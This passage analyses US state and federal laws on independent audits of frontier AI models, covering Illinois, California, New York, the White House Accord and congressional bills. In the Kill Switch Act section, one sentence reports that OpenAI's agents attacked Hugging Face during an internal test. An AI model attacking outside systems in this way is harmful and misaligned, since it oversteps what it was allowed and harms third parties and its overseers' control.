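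This limits what the public can learn from a good audit result. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a test. A new model scores 79%, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and followed its own rule, but doesn't have to say whether 80% was a sensible limit or whether the test measured the danger. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a better report than one that promised more and fell slightly short.

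Checking that companies keep their promises is still useful. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments does this, and the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers of AI, contrasts such audits with the approach it prefers. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it argues that verifiers should use their own tools to examine the models themselves. The Illinois bill doesn't clearly entitle an auditor to do so. It grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but doesn't mention running tests on a model.

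To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises without copying anything or taking notes. A ban on notes could make an audit much harder, because the auditor has to compare hundreds of records and explain its method.

Under the bill, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side can have "a financial interest in the other party", a phrase the bill doesn't define. If it refers only to ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic while selling its clients services based on Claude. If it covers any financial stake in the other's success, Accenture probably couldn't.

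Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The published version must describe what kind of material was removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The report also names everyone who worked on the audit and lists their conflicts of interest. Unlike the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, the Illinois authorities appear to receive only the redacted report, even on request. However, another clause implies that they may obtain a complete one.

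The bill's penalties are small. A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the state's attorney general can sue. One million dollars is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, and 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, which would be $30 million for that company. For the largest developers, reputational damage from an unfavourable report will probably matter far more than the fine.

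The bill protects employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or managers. Developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the employee who reported a concern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the bill doesn't list auditors among those to whom employees can report with this protection, so an employee who could safely tell the attorney general about a failed safeguard might still hesitate to tell the auditor.

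### California: auditors first, audits later

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that set rules for auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. An IVO can charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

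This could create several competing auditors, which would reduce the dependence on METR and a few others. But each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so a developer could hire the IVO whose methods suited its model and never publish an unwelcome report. The law doesn't require the IVO to publish what it finds about a model. Each IVO's yearly report to the state covers its methods, its funding and changes to its governance.

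A company's main legal incentive to hire an IVO is that an audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a sensible compromise, because companies would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor if a clean audit gave complete protection.

AB 1405 covers a broader group of auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone offering or carrying out such an audit must register with the state first. Registration doesn't mean the state has tested an auditor's competence, but people can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

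Its rules on independence are stricter than the Illinois ones in several respects:

- Auditors can't have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This is broad enough to raise questions about Accenture.
- They can't audit systems that they helped to build.
- Nobody can seek or discuss a job with the company while working on its audit.
- Nobody can audit work for which they had significant responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

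In Bak-Coleman's example, an evaluator discussed a job at Anthropic during METR's assessment. That would break the third rule in a covered audit, but METR's assessment probably wouldn't have counted as one because it measured the pace of research, not compliance with state law. An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version dropped this ban. Licensed accounting firms that follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules.

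Registered auditors must also list what they couldn't assess and any important gaps in their access. Readers of AI audits need this information, but AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it.

Standards for AI audits are still missing, and BSA, a software industry group, objected that California was creating an auditing regime before they existed (MLex, 2026). But the laws leave time to develop them, and SB 813 directs the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to convene engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts to identify more. Waiting for complete standards would also delay training auditors, whom Illinois will need a year before California's register becomes compulsory.

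OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws and the Illinois one. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source. The version it analysed would have created a special state commission, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. Other states are trying Fathom's idea too. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a study in April 2026 and that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, in which the state sets the safety outcomes.

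### New York State leaves audits out

New York State's RAISE Act, which is separate from the city's law on hiring tools, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB-53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Both laws say developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but a developer that uses very few could presumably comply by saying so.

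MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that California and New York both considered audit requirements but dropped them from their final laws. Seth and Sankarapu recount that California's SB-1047 would have required a third party to judge the safety of some models. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB-53 replaced that requirement with disclosure. A New York regulator can therefore punish a company for failing to publish its framework, but won't receive an independent opinion on whether the company followed it.

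### Washington's promise and its proposals

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments, whose terms it set itself, towards its commitments. The administration had promised voluntary assessments in a June executive order, but MLex reported in September that the administration was facing criticism for keeping the details private.

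Congress has several proposals but hasn't passed any. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft included a three-year block on state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

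Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as setting national standards for independent audits, transparency and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, which could block further state laws like the one in Illinois.

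That clause is now changing. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but let more protective ones stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unavailable ten days later. Illinois has prepared for a federal law. Under its bill, developers could comply by following federal rules, provided those rules require audits at least as strict.

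Ted Lieu, a Democrat, is drafting the main rival bill, which covers testing, audits and disclosure and would let states go further. He has already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with a Republican colleague. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents during structured tests. A few days before the act was introduced, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, using a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the act might not have covered that incident.

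Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Safety outcomes or audit methods?

The most important difference between the proposals is whether a federal body would decide what counts as safe enough or only how auditors should work. Fathom compared the House draft with policy papers that Anthropic and OpenAI published around the same time. All three would give a role to CAISI, the federal centre now called CAISSI:

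| | June House draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the federal centre would set | Safety outcomes | Safety outcomes | Audit methods |
| Who would examine the developer | Verifiers licensed by the centre | Qualified independent evaluators, with licensing and pooled funding | An auditor that the developer retains |
| Power over a dangerous model | Attorneys general can ask a court to intervene | Government can block or deter its release | Government can only advise |

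Fathom prefers rules about outcomes to rules about methods, because they define "safe enough". The trial of novices described earlier shows why neither kind is sufficient alone. A federal rule about methods could require at least 335 people in each group and publication of every trial. That would make the result reliable, but one developer could still set its limit at 10 percentage points and another at 25.

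A rule about outcomes could let every developer's model add at most 10 percentage points to novices' success rate without specifying the size of the trial. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with a web search and 30% with the model, so the model actually adds 20 points. With 40 people in each group, it would appear to add less than 10 points in about one trial out of ten. With 335 in each group, this would happen in fewer than one trial in 1,000, so a developer under this rule would have good reason to keep its trials small.

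Standards for methods are easier to start with, because a regulator can require full reporting and adequate samples before anyone agrees on a risk limit. Standards for outcomes require both an agreed limit and a valid test. But if the law covers only methods, developers will keep deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Fathom comparison predates the FRONTIER Act. According to the bill's published summary, it would set uniform standards for audits and risk assessments, but these may not include a limit that every model must meet.

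None of the laws now in place sets such a limit for frontier models. The table compares them with the Accord and the two proposals by Obernolte and Trahan:

| Regime and status | Who sets the measure | Who can see or repeat the evidence | Who appoints and pays the auditor | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (in force) | The city sets the ratio but no limit | The public sees a summary | The employer or the tool's vendor | Fines for not auditing or publishing, but none for a poor ratio |
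| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | EU law sets duties, and companies often supply the benchmarks | Regulators see full reports, and approved researchers can get data | The platform | A plan to fix problems, and fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers set risk limits, which the Commission can challenge | The Commission and its experts | The Commission for its own evaluations, the developer for those under the Code | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on the model |
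| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer, in its framework | The auditor sees unredacted documents, the public a redacted report | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (rules due by 2028 and 2029) | Each auditor proposes its own methods | The company gets the report and need not publish it | The developer, if it wants an audit | The state can remove a bad auditor, but a model can't fail |
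| New York State, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer, in its framework | The public sees what the developer publishes | No audit required | Civil penalties for breaking the law's own duties |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The companies | Whatever the companies allow | No outside body can appoint one | No legal penalty |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | The federal centre | Licensed verifiers, who alert attorneys general | The centre licenses verifiers | Court orders or penalties |
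| FRONTIER Act (proposal under revision) | National standards for audits | Depends on the revised text | Depends on the revised text | Depends on the revised text |
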